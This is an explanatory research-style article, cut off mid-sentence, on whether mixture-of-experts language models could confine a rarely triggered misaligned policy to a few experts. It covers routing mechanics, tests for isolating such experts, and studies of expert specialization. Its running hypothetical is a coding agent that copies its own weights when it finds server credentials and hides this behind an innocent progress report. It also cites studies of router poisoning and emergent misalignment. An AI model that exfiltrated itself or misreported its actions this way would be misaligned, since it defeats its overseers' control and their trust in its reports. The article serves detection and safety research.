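# Could a mixture-of-experts model confine a rarely used misaligned policy to a few experts?

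## How a mixture-of-experts model works

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each piece of input. Most of the largest language models with public weights now use this design. Because each input leaves most of the model idle, some parts might rarely run. This raises the question of whether a model could confine a misaligned policy, meaning a consistent way of acting toward ends that its developers and users did not intend, to experts that run only in rare situations. Nobody appears to have reported a case that arose on its own. How plausible such a case is depends on the details of how these models work.

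A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state. This list initially represents only the token itself. Each layer then updates it, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each transformer layer updates a token's hidden state in two steps. First, attention compares the token with the tokens before it and adds information from the relevant ones, so "bank" gets a different hidden state in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. Then a feed-forward network takes each token's hidden state separately, multiplies it by a few large matrices with a nonlinear function in between, and adds the result back. Because both steps add to the hidden state rather than replace it, later layers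 can still use what earlier layers contributed.

In a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in a given layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces that network with several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router, a small linear map that scores the experts for each token. The attention layers are unchanged. Each token uses only some of the model's parameters, which reduces computation. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) built a fully open MoE model with 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active for each token, and found that MoE models train about twice as fast as dense models with the same number of active parameters. The hardware must still hold all 6.9 billion parameters in memory.

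### One routing step

Let x be the hidden state that reaches an expert layer with N experts, E₁ to E_N. The router is a matrix with one row of weights, wᵢ, for each expert. The score of expert i is the dot product of its row with the hidden state:

rᵢ = wᵢ · x

Top-k routing keeps the k experts with the highest scores; call this set S. Each selected expert also gets a gate weight, the number that multiplies its output. In OLMoE the gate weight comes from a softmax, a function that turns the N scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

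gᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ) if i is in S, and gᵢ = 0 otherwise

The layer runs the selected experts, multiplies each output by its gate weight and sums them:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), over the experts i in S

Leaving aside some rescaling, the next layer receives x + y.

In a toy example with four experts and k = 2, the hidden state has only two entries, x = (1, 1).

| Expert | Router row | Score | Softmax value | Gate weight |
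|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 2 | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Experts 2 and 4 run. If expert 2 returns (1, −1) and expert 4 returns (1, 1), then y = 0.61 × (1, −1) + 0.22 × (1, 1) = (0.83, −0.39), and the new hidden state is (1.83, 0.61). Experts 1 and 3 do not run, so replacing all their weights with random numbers would not change this layer's output for this token.

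Another token, with hidden state (−1, 0.5), gets the scores −0.5, −1.25, 1.0 and 0.5. Experts 3 and 4 now run, and expert 3, which scored lowest for the first token, scores highest. Because only the two highest-scoring experts run, a modest change in the hidden state can replace one expert with another. If the first token's hidden state had been (1, 0.4), expert 4 would have scored 0.4 and expert 1 would have scored 0.5, so expert 1 would have run instead of expert 4.

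Designs differ in how they set the gate weights. In the example, the two weights sum to 0.83. If the router's scores for all the experts were closer together, the sum would be much smaller, which would shrink the layer's output. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) write in *Mixture-of-Experts* that many recent models divide the selected weights by their sum for this reason. Here that gives 0.73 and 0.27. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters active (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024), replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, which maps each score to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. After division by the sum, the same scores would give much more even weights of 0.55 and 0.45. DeepSeek-V3 also adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score for load balancing, which means pushing experts toward equal shares of the tokens during training. The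 bias affects which experts the router selects but not their gate weights.

Some models add a shared expert, which runs for every token whatever the router's scores are. With shared experts F₁, F₂ and so on, the layer's output in DeepSeek-V3 becomes

y = Σ Fⱼ(x) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where the first sum covers all the shared experts, without gate weights, and the second covers the selected experts as before. The idea, as ElKady and colleagues explain it, is that shared experts capture broadly useful patterns of language and leave the routed ones free for what is specific to the token and its context. Developers disagree about whether this helps. Muennighoff and colleagues tested a shared expert, found it ineffective and left it out of OLMoE.

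### The size of real models

According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major frontier model with downloadable weights in 2025 and 2026 is an MoE transformer. The leaders at the end of 2026 fit that description. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo first among American ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of the company's MoE model Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token, according to Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026) lists more MoE models, including Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro,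 with 384 routed experts. Less is public about closed models, though Muennighoff and colleagues list Google's Gemini 1.5 as an MoE model and GPT-4 as reportedly one.

The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the arrangement now most common in the family as top-k routing for each token over many small experts, with an optional shared expert. Four models illustrate the range. OLMoE and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B are small enough for academic laboratories to study in detail. Marin 535B-A23B finished its main training run in November 2026, and Dial (2026) explains each of its design choices in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*. The figures for Kimi K3 come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card.

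| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Active / total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 1.3 billion / 6.9 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0 | about 3 billion / 30 billion |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 48 | 384 | 8 | 2 | 23 billion / 535 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 93 (one of them dense) | 896 | 16 | 2 | 104 billion / 2.8 trillion |

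For each token, OLMoE runs one in eight of a layer's routed experts, and Kimi K3 runs one in 56. The average routed expert in Kimi K3 therefore runs for fewer than two tokens in a hundred, and an expert in such a model would have to run much less often than that to count as "rarely used".

### What routing leaves fixed

The router in an MoE model selects experts separately for each token at each layer, and no step assigns a whole question or reply to one expert. A 500-token answer from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers, therefore involves 24,000 separate selections. Two tokens in one sentence can go to different experts, as ElKady and colleagues point out. The same word can also go to different experts in different contexts, because attention has already mixed the context into its hidden state. An expert is used throughout a reply only if the hidden state of token after token gives it a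 high score.

Each layer has its own router and its own experts, and the numbering is arbitrary, so expert 17 in layer 5 has no special tie to expert 17 in layer 6. A token's expert path is the sequence of expert sets that it passes through from the first layer to the last. OLMoE chooses 8 of 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. There are about 4.4 billion ways to make each choice, which allows some 10¹⁵⁴ paths, and real text can use only a tiny fraction of them. A hidden policy that takes several layers to compute would need suitable experts in several layers, and the separate routers of those layers would all have to select them on the same occasions. Alternatively, one layer's experts could do the decisive part of the computation, and components that run for every token could do the rest.

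Those common components are large, and they include attention and, in some models, shared experts, all of which run for every token. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on generating text faster with Kimi K3, gives dimensions for the model's expert layers that work out to about 33 million parameters per routed expert. With 896 of them in each of 92 layers, the routed experts hold roughly 2.7 trillion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters. Each token uses only 16 per layer, or 1,472 in all, and these account for about 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters. The other 55 billion or so, more than half, belong to components that run for every token. A rarely selected expert therefore works on hidden states that the common components have already processed, and its output goes back through those components in the next layer.

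### Why the question arises

Developers learn how a model behaves by giving it tasks and examining its outputs, and much of safety training works by rewarding or correcting outputs. Both depend on the contexts that developers think to try. Imagine a coding agent that behaves well in almost all contexts but copies its own weights elsewhere when it finds credentials for the servers that store them. Finding the credentials would be the trigger context, the kind of situation in which the misaligned policy acts. If the experts responsible ran only in that context, and testers never tried it, those experts would contribute nothing to the outputs that testers saw, just as experts 1 and 3 contributed nothing in the toy example. Good test results would then be evidence only about the other experts.

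A dense model could also behave well until a trigger appears, and many of its neurons stay close to zero on most inputs. In an MoE model, however, an unselected expert contributes exactly zero, and the design specifies which parameters belong to each expert. Engineers can log which experts run for every token in every test, and can switch any of them off.

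## What it would mean for an expert to hold a hidden policy

Engineers can do little with logs and off-switches until they decide what would count as finding a hidden policy. Suppose the coding agent that copies its own weights when it finds the right credentials is an MoE model, and its engineers suspect a small set of experts, perhaps one in each of a few layers. The policy is isolated in that set to the extent that the set passes four tests.

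| Test | What the engineers do | Result if the policy is isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Log when the suspected experts run | They run mainly in trigger contexts |
| Necessity | Ablate them (switch them off) in trigger contexts | The behavior disappears |
| Sufficiency | Force them to run in other contexts | The behavior appears there |
| Exclusivity | Ablate them in other contexts | Little else changes |

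*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), which studies parts of dense models, defines necessity in the same way but sufficiency more strictly, requiring the part to produce the behavior when added to a minimal network. The test above keeps the whole model in place, so an expert can pass by triggering abilities that lie elsewhere in the model.

### Passing one test and failing another

Selectivity is a hard test to pass because trigger contexts are rare. Suppose that one token in a million belongs to a trigger context, and that an expert runs for all of those tokens and for one in a thousand of the others. That is far less often than the average routed expert in Kimi K3 runs, yet only about one in a thousand of the tokens this expert processes comes from a trigger context. Measures of association can hide how small that share is. In *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, Wang, Chen and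 colleagues (2025) looked for experts tied to reasoning with a score that is 0 for independence and 1 for perfect co-occurrence. The expert in this example would score about 0.5.

An expert can also be perfectly selective and have nothing to do with the policy. For example, expert 17 in layer 20 of the coding agent might run only when credentials appear in the text, and help reproduce long random strings correctly. When engineers ablate it, the agent still tries to copy its weights, perhaps with a mistyped password, so the expert is selective but not necessary. Expert 40 in layer 3 might help process every file path. Ablating it stops the copying and much of the agent's honest work, so it is necessary for the policy but neither selective nor exclusive.

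Real models contain extreme versions of expert 40. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made the model produce repetitive, uninformative text. In the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, removing ten experts cut the average score on five benchmarks from 75.6 to 1.8, while removing random experts left it at 75.5. The same few experts stood out on every kind of text the researchers used. Removing them would eliminate any misaligned policy along with nearly all of the model's other abilities.

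Expert 17 also has a real counterpart. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* reports that inputs containing a trigger took a distinctive route through OLMoE before anyone had tampered with the model. The expert was therefore already selective for the trigger, but the route did not drive the output. The route began to drive the output, and the expert became necessary for it, only after the researchers had trained the router on contaminated data with the experts frozen.

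More generally, how much an expert is used is a poor guide to how much the model needs it. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested four statistics that developers use to decide which experts to remove, such as how often an expert runs. At 200 token positions for each statistic and layer, they ablated the highest-ranked running expert and, separately, the lowest-ranked one. None of the statistics reliably predicted which ablation would do more harm in any of the three models tested. They used ordinary Wikipedia text, so the result does not directly cover a rare behavior, but it is a reason not to infer an expert's effect from a log of its use.

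Failing a necessity test is weaker evidence than passing one, because ablation can miss experts that contribute to the behavior. If either of two experts can trigger the behavior alone, ablating one at a time changes nothing, so each passes the sufficiency test but fails the necessity test. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that earlier work had found this kind of redundancy hiding components from searches. Later parts of a network can also compensate for an ablated component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed this after ablating single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The compensation was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts.

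How exclusively an expert holds a hidden policy is probably a matter of degree. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) describes a search for the experts behind individual facts. Ablating the experts found for a question often made the model fail that question, though far from always. Ablating experts found for other questions did only slightly more damage than ablating random ones, so few of the experts were generalists. According to the paper, one expert may still store several unrelated facts, so an expert that stored part of a hidden policy might also store unrelated things.

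### A gate weight is not a probability

The phrase "mixture of experts" suggests a model that sometimes hands control to a different predictor. That was literally true of the original design, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues. Each expert was a complete network that produced a whole answer, and a gating network gave the probability that a random switch would pick that expert's answer. If pᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to input x, the system as a whole gives it with probability

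p(y | x) = Σ gᵢ pᵢ(y | x)

Here the gate gᵢ is the probability that expert i determines the output. In a present-day expert layer, gᵢ is only the weight on expert i's vector in a sum that later layers transform.

The difference can be large. Suppose there are two experts with gates of 0.99 and 0.01. In some situation the first would act badly with probability 0.001 and the second with probability 0.9. In a true mixture, the probability of a bad act is

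0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.010, or 1.0%

Most of that comes from the second expert. *Mixtures-of-Experts* (Jacobs, 2008) applies Bayes' rule to this kind of system. By that rule, the chance that the second expert produced a given bad act is 0.009 / 0.00999, or about 90%.

Now suppose that the experts contribute log-odds instead, and the model averages those before it computes a probability. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives −6.91 for the first expert and 2.20 for the second. The weighted average is

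0.99 × (−6.91) + 0.01 × 2.20 ≈ −6.82

This is a probability of about 0.11%, barely above the first expert's 0.1%. The second expert has almost no effect, and it no longer makes sense to ask which expert determined the output, because it was a blend of both.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, compared the same two operations in language models: averaging finished probabilities, and averaging the vectors or scores used to compute them. They showed that the second operation is mathematically equivalent to a single predictor with one averaged vector. A real MoE model is more complex than the second operation because the sum usually passes through many more layers before it becomes a probability.

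However, an expert with a small gate weight can still be harmful. In the true mixture, a gate of 0.01 limits the second expert's contribution to one percentage point, but the sum has no such limit because the expert's output can be any size. If it contributed log-odds of 700 instead of 2.20, the average would be about 0.16 and the probability of a bad act about 54%. The figure of 700 is arbitrary, but experts' outputs differ widely in size. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Su and colleagues recorded a peak output value of 744 for the top-ranked expert and 12.1 for the tenth.

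A gate weight of 0.01 does not mean that the model is misaligned with probability 1%. *Modeling Expert Interactions in Sparse Mixture of Experts via Graph Structures* (2025) does treat the gates as probabilities over which expert produced a layer's output, but these apply to one token at one layer, while a policy extends over many tokens and layers. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) describes the computation more closely. It shows that an expert layer is equivalent to a single very wide feed-forward network in which most of the units are off for any given input. On that view, an expert is a block of units that turn on and off together.

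Adding experts' outputs together, instead of choosing one expert, also affects what the experts learn. Jacobs and colleagues moved to a random switch because adding outputs did not encourage experts to specialize. When outputs are added, each expert has to correct whatever error the others leave, so the experts become tightly coupled and many of them contribute to every case. Top-k routing limits how many experts contribute, but the selected ones are still coupled in this way.

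Even when a model is a true mixture, it can be hard to tell from its behavior what each expert does. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) studies how well the individual experts in a simple statistical mixture can be recovered from data. Its guarantee for the mixture's overall predictions holds however similar the experts are, but its guarantee for the individual experts weakens as they become more alike, because changes in the experts and in their weights can partly cancel out.

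### Recognizing, being disposed and being able

The coding agent needs three things to carry out its policy. It has to recognize that it has found the right credentials. It needs a disposition to respond by copying itself and keeping quiet about it. And it needs the skills to write shell commands, plan a sequence of steps, and compose an innocent-looking progress report. Any of these could in principle be confined to a few experts, but some are more likely to be than others.

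The skills are the part of the policy least likely to be confined to a few experts. An expert processes each token separately, so it cannot carry out a plan that extends over hundreds of tokens by itself. The agent also uses the same skills for legitimate work. Copying a server's files, for example, is much the same task in a backup as in a theft, so there is no obvious reason for training to build a second set of skills for the trigger context. A single expert may also be too small to hold the skills, since a routed expert in Kimi K3 holds only about 0.03% of the parameters active for a token.

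Experiments also suggest that no single expert holds a model's command of language. Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts from one layer of OLMoE at a time. The typical probability of the correct next token fell by at most about 8% for the layers they tested among the first ten, and by about 35% for the last layer.

A different architecture could change this. *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs* (2026) describes a robot controller that, unlike these language models, selects experts once and uses the same selection in every layer, so each expert comes to implement a complete behavior.

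A disposition may need much less room. Evidence comes from emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In one experiment in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) froze a dense 14-billion-parameter model and trained only a rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice. Such an adapter reads a single number from its input and writes a single direction into its output. The model began to give misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions. All the skills it used for this were in the frozen weights, and the adapter only changed how the model applied them. An expert has far more capacity than a rank-1 adapter, so size alone would not prevent it from having the same effect. It is less clear how stable this effect is, because Rao and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on superficial features of the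 training data, such as the length of the answers.

Wang and colleagues report something similar in an MoE model. They picked two experts in DeepSeek-R1 that tended to run at the marker that opens the model's reasoning, and multiplied their gate weights by 64 whenever the router selected them. The model then solved 25 of 30 problems from a mathematics competition instead of 22. On the next year's problems, which the researchers had not used to choose the experts or the multiplier, it solved 22 instead of 19. Three extra problems in 30 is weak evidence, and the researchers call the "cognitive expert" hypothetical. If the effect is real, the two experts probably influence how the model uses mathematical abilities that lie elsewhere, rather than containing those abilities.

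In the realistic version of the isolation hypothesis, therefore, a few experts act as a switch. They would respond to the trigger context by adding a vector that shifts the rest of the model toward the misaligned policy, and the rest of the model would supply the planning and language skills needed to carry it out. Such experts could pass all four tests, including sufficiency, without containing any of those skills.

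### The argument in five premises

For a model to confine a misaligned policy in this way without anyone intending it, five things would have to be true.

1. The router can recognize the trigger context. At some layer, the hidden states in trigger contexts must differ from others in a way that a simple linear score can pick up.
2. Experts divide along that line. Training must actually lead the router to send trigger contexts to different experts, when it could divide tokens by language, topic or punctuation instead.
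3. Load balancing permits a rarely used expert. If training forces every expert to take a fair share of tokens, the suspected experts will have other work, and selectivity and exclusivity will fail.
4. Training puts the policy there and fails to remove it. The trigger context, or something like it, must come up often enough for the experts to learn the policy, and later safety training must leave them essentially unchanged.
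5. The rest of the network does not carry the policy too. Otherwise ablating the experts will not remove it.

Isolation requires all five premises to hold. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all held would be about 33%. They are surely not independent, since safety training is more likely to miss an expert that rarely runs. The fourth premise also contains a tension, because the trigger context has to be common enough in training to teach the policy but rare enough in safety training for the policy to survive.

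The fifth premise concerns components outside the routed experts, such as attention, so it is easy to overlook. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) made a small dense model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice. When they replaced the outputs of five of its attention heads with those of the original model, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%. Replacing random heads had no such effect. The rate also fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in a version trained on bad medical advice, and from 41.7% to 11.1% in one trained on bad sports advice. The test used only nine prompts, but it suggests that attention can carry much of a misaligned disposition and that the rest can be spread over other components. If an MoE model learned its policy in this way, no set of experts would pass the necessity test.

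If one of the five premises is false, the policy cannot be confined to a few experts, but the model is no safer, because the policy could still exist elsewhere in it. A policy spread across many components can stay inactive until its trigger appears, as it can in a dense model. It may even be harder to remove, because engineers could not get rid of it by deleting a few experts, as they could with an isolated policy.

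## What experts specialize in

The second premise of the isolation argument says that experts divide along the line between trigger contexts and everything else, so it depends on how training sorts tokens among experts. In the first open MoE language models, training seemed to sort tokens mostly by word, rather than by subject, such as medicine or law, as the name "expert" suggests. If training did sort tokens by subject, an expert for the moment when a coding agent finds the right credentials would just be a narrower case of the same specialization.

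### Words and grammar

*OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained a family of MoE models with up to 34 billion parameters and counted how many tokens from different kinds of text each expert received. Most experts showed no strong preference for any source, such as books or code, or for any of four programming languages. They specialized more by human language, with Japanese and Korean tokens both going disproportionately to expert 14. Specialization was clearest for single tokens. The token "ed" went to the same few experts whatever word it ended. Expert 30 favored "have", "has" and "had", while expert 31 favored "can", "will" and "would". These token preferences could also make an expert seem to specialize in a subject when it did not. Expert 21 received much of the mathematics and code, apparently because it favored equals signs and line breaks, which are common in both.

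These assignments formed early in training and barely changed afterward, even when the researchers altered the mix of data and the training objective. They found the same dependence on token identity in a model from DeepSeek but not in Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI. They guessed that Mistral had built Mixtral from copies of a trained dense model, which would have left its experts very similar.

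Routing by token identity would rule out the isolation hypothesis almost completely. The token "key" would go to the same experts in a programming tutorial and in a file of stolen passwords, so no expert could run only on the password file.

Mixtral's developers looked for specialization by subject in *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024). They measured how often each of the eight experts ran in the first, middle and last layers on parts of The Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. The proportions were nearly the same for scientific papers, medical abstracts and philosophy. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems differed, and only slightly. The patterns they did find were closer to syntax. For example, indentation in code always went to the same experts. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) also reports no specialization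 by topic when the router chose experts for each token, and only weak specialization when it chose once for a whole sequence.

However, deeper routers seem to respond to something that lasts longer than a single word. In Mixtral's middle layer, the same expert ranked first for two consecutive tokens 24% to 28% of the time, depending on the source of the text. Chance would give 12.5%, and the first layer's rate was about 14%.

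Routers may respond partly to grammar. In *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) recorded the paths that 116,379 English tokens took through the experts of six models. They then trained a small classifier to predict each token's part of speech from its path alone. The classifier was right for 75% of tokens in OLMoE and 89% in Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, two of the 16 experts handled 85% of the punctuation, compared with the 12.5% they would have handled if it had been routed evenly.

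It is unclear how much of this reflects grammar. Guessing each word's most common part of speech is right 91% of the time, and the same words could appear in both the training and the test data. So the classifier may have learned which paths belong to which words.

Two papers also found that experts' specialties overlap. In the bilingual model of *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), the router tended to send grammatical test items to experts 1 and 3 and syntactic ones to experts 3 to 5, but no category had an expert to itself. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) compares three ways of training a model on several tasks. Ordinary training, with or without load balancing, spread each task over many experts. Each task went mainly to one expert only when the training objective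 explicitly rewarded the router for matching tasks to experts. Accuracy was about the same in all three cases.

### The same experts in every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) challenge specialization more strongly in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They gave three models multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, grouped into nine domains such as physics, humanities and law. At the end of each question, they recorded the router's softmax value for every expert, and they averaged these values by domain. They then identified the experts that ranked near the top in more than 80% of the domains, and kept those that best combined a high rank with a steady one.

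In each layer, this left a "standing committee" of a few experts. In the layers reported in detail, two to five experts received 30% to 44% of the total routing weight in OLMoE, 51% to 67% in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 61% to 71% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The last result is the most surprising, because DeepSeek-V2-Lite already has two shared experts meant to handle the general work.

Words like "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly activated experts in the committee, whatever the subject. Technical terms, such as chemical symbols and financial jargon, activated many different experts outside the committee, depending on context.

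The committee may partly reflect the method used to find it. By default, Wang and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end alike, so some members may just specialize in how those prompts end. Membership also depended on how many experts the model could use per token. When the researchers ran OLMoE with six instead of eight, only 39% of the original members remained.

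They also ablated the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. In each of the three layers they highlight, ablation reduced the share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and raised the share of questions without an answer from 3% to more than a third. They acknowledge that they did not ablate randomly chosen experts for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the damage was specific to the committee.

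If the finding holds, a committee member would fail the selectivity test because it runs on almost every subject. A rarely used policy would have to be in one of the other experts, which handle the specialized material.

### Narrow tasks or unrelated bundles

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) argues that an expert usually specializes in a narrow task, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than in a subject or a word. According to the paper, earlier researchers had looked for the wrong kind of specialty.

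To find an expert's task, they first searched for the passages in which it had the most influence. They measured influence by the length of the vector that the expert adds to the layer's output:

influence of expert i = gᵢ × ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

The researchers labelled hundreds of experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and a model from Baidu. For each expert, a language model read the 20 passages with the highest peaks and wrote a one-sentence label. A second model then read 10 new passages in which the expert was active and 10 in which it was not, and judged which ones fitted the label.

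Some of the labels are narrow. One expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran. An expert in OLMoE completes role-playing game rules, for example by following "DR" with "Damage Reduction". The main roles the labels describe are building words from fragments, continuing grammatical structures, supplying knowledge of a field and keeping formatting valid.

Researchers tested whether the labels predict what experts do by writing new sentences for 30 experts in OLMoE. For example, in a sentence about the elephant in the room, the expert labeled for that phrase should run at "the" and push the model toward "room". In most cases, the target expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, it was not selected 80% of the time. That figure means little by itself, because the average expert in OLMoE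 is not selected for 87.5% of tokens, but the contrast with the matching sentences supports the labels.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reach a nearly opposite conclusion. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a hidden state as a short list of active features, many of which a person can interpret. For each expert, they found the 20 features that most affected whether the router selected it. They also sorted the features by meaning into about 50 groups and counted how many groups each expert's 20 features fell into.

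If an expert had one coherent specialty, its features should all fall into one group. If they were a random selection, they would fall into

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6 groups

on average, assuming groups of equal size. The actual averages were 10.8 in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. That is about two thirds of the way from perfect coherence to randomness. One expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs", and another to medical conditions and electronic components.

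One group out of 50 is a strict standard, since a broad subject such as programming could easily span several groups. But no reasonable grouping would put herbs and preprocessor directives together.

Lasy and colleagues call this pattern superposed specialization. They think it arises because a layer has far fewer experts than there are kinds of text, so each expert must handle several. If two kinds of text often appear together, the computations they need may interfere with each other inside one expert. Spices and preprocessor directives almost never appear together, so they can share an expert with little interference. Load balancing may also contribute to the pattern by making routers spread similar tokens over many experts.

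### Why the two scores differ

Both groups tested whether a language model could use their descriptions to tell when an expert was active. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found). Herbst and colleagues report scores above 0.8 for most experts. When Lasy and colleagues tested that group's labeling method themselves, it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Their own descriptions, which list an expert's separate roles, scored 0.49 and 0.60.

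Much of the gap comes from the mix of passages in each test. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, while Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative ones, which is closer to how often an expert runs. Suppose a label fits 80% of the passages in which the expert is active and wrongly fits 20% of the others. Of the passages the label fits, the expert would be active in 80% in the first test but only about 41% in the second.

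| Test set | Correct "yes" answers | Wrong "yes" answers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 positive, 10 negative | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 15 positive, 85 negative | 12 | 17 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The label is equally good in both rows. Lasy and colleagues point out that even a judge that always answered "yes" would score 0.67 on the first test. The same judge would score only 0.26 on the second.

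According to Lasy and colleagues, the earlier test also drew its positive passages from those in which the expert was most active, and accepted a rough fit. Their own test used any passages in which the router had selected the expert, and required the context to match. A label can therefore be accurate for the passages in which an expert is most active but reveal little about the others it processes. For 19% of the experts in OLMoE, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero on the later test.

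Both questions matter for a hidden policy. Looking at when an expert has the most influence might show how it can affect the model's behavior, but the exclusivity test is about everything else the expert does. The broader test is more relevant to that, and its results are discouraging even for the better method. In gpt-oss-20b, more than half of the passages that matched an expert's description were ones in which the expert never ran.

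### Neurons inside mixed experts

Each neuron in an expert computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed direction to the expert's output in proportion to it. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied specialization at this level in six models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They scored each neuron's importance for a type of text by adding up its contributions over all the tokens:

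importance = √( Σ (g × a)² ) × ‖w‖

Here g is the expert's gate weight for a token, a is the neuron's activation and w is the direction the neuron adds. The texts covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code.

They then took the top 6.25% of the neurons in each layer for each text sample and compared the selections. Two samples of the same type of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples of different types shared 15% to 24%. Random selections would have shared about 6%. Models therefore use different parts of their expert layers for different kinds of text.

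Neurons important for only one type of text are concentrated in certain experts but not confined to them. For each type of text, Zhou and colleagues identified a set of experts that held a disproportionate share of these neurons. Each set made up 13% to 23% of the experts but held 66% to 83% of the neurons important for that type alone. The router also sent these experts a larger share of that type's tokens than of other text, by 4 to 26 percentage points. However, the same experts also processed other types of text.

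Neurons within the experts also specialized. The researchers calculated how much two selections of neurons would overlap if both were drawn at random from within the same experts. The actual overlap was 22 to 40 points higher. An expert used for both medicine and code may therefore use largely different neurons for each.

Another study from the same month found some much cleaner experts. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features for each layer. An active feature's strength is a weighted sum of the entries in the layer's output, and that output is itself a weighted sum of the experts' outputs. With v for the feature's weights and b for a constant, this gives

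feature strength = v · y + b = Σ gᵢ (v · Eᵢ(x)) + b

A feature's strength is exactly the sum of one contribution from each expert. The researchers averaged these contributions over a large body of text and assigned each feature to every expert that supplied at least a fifth of its positive contributions. More than half of the features in each layer had exactly one such expert.

A language model judged that 86.7% of the features sampled from expert 50 in layer 30 concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% of those sampled from all the other experts. For a geometry expert the figures were 78.1% and 2.0%, and for an expert in web page code they were 78.6% and 3.5%. The features of expert 72, however, concerned two unrelated topics, algorithms and physical fitness, much like the preprocessor directives and spices in the other study.

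### How the findings fit together

Most of these results are compatible, because an expert can be highly specialized and still spend most of its time on something else. Suppose that Java makes up 0.5% of all text, and that a Java expert runs for 90% of Java tokens. Suppose also that it runs for 6.25% of tokens overall, which is the average in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The share of its tokens that are Java is then

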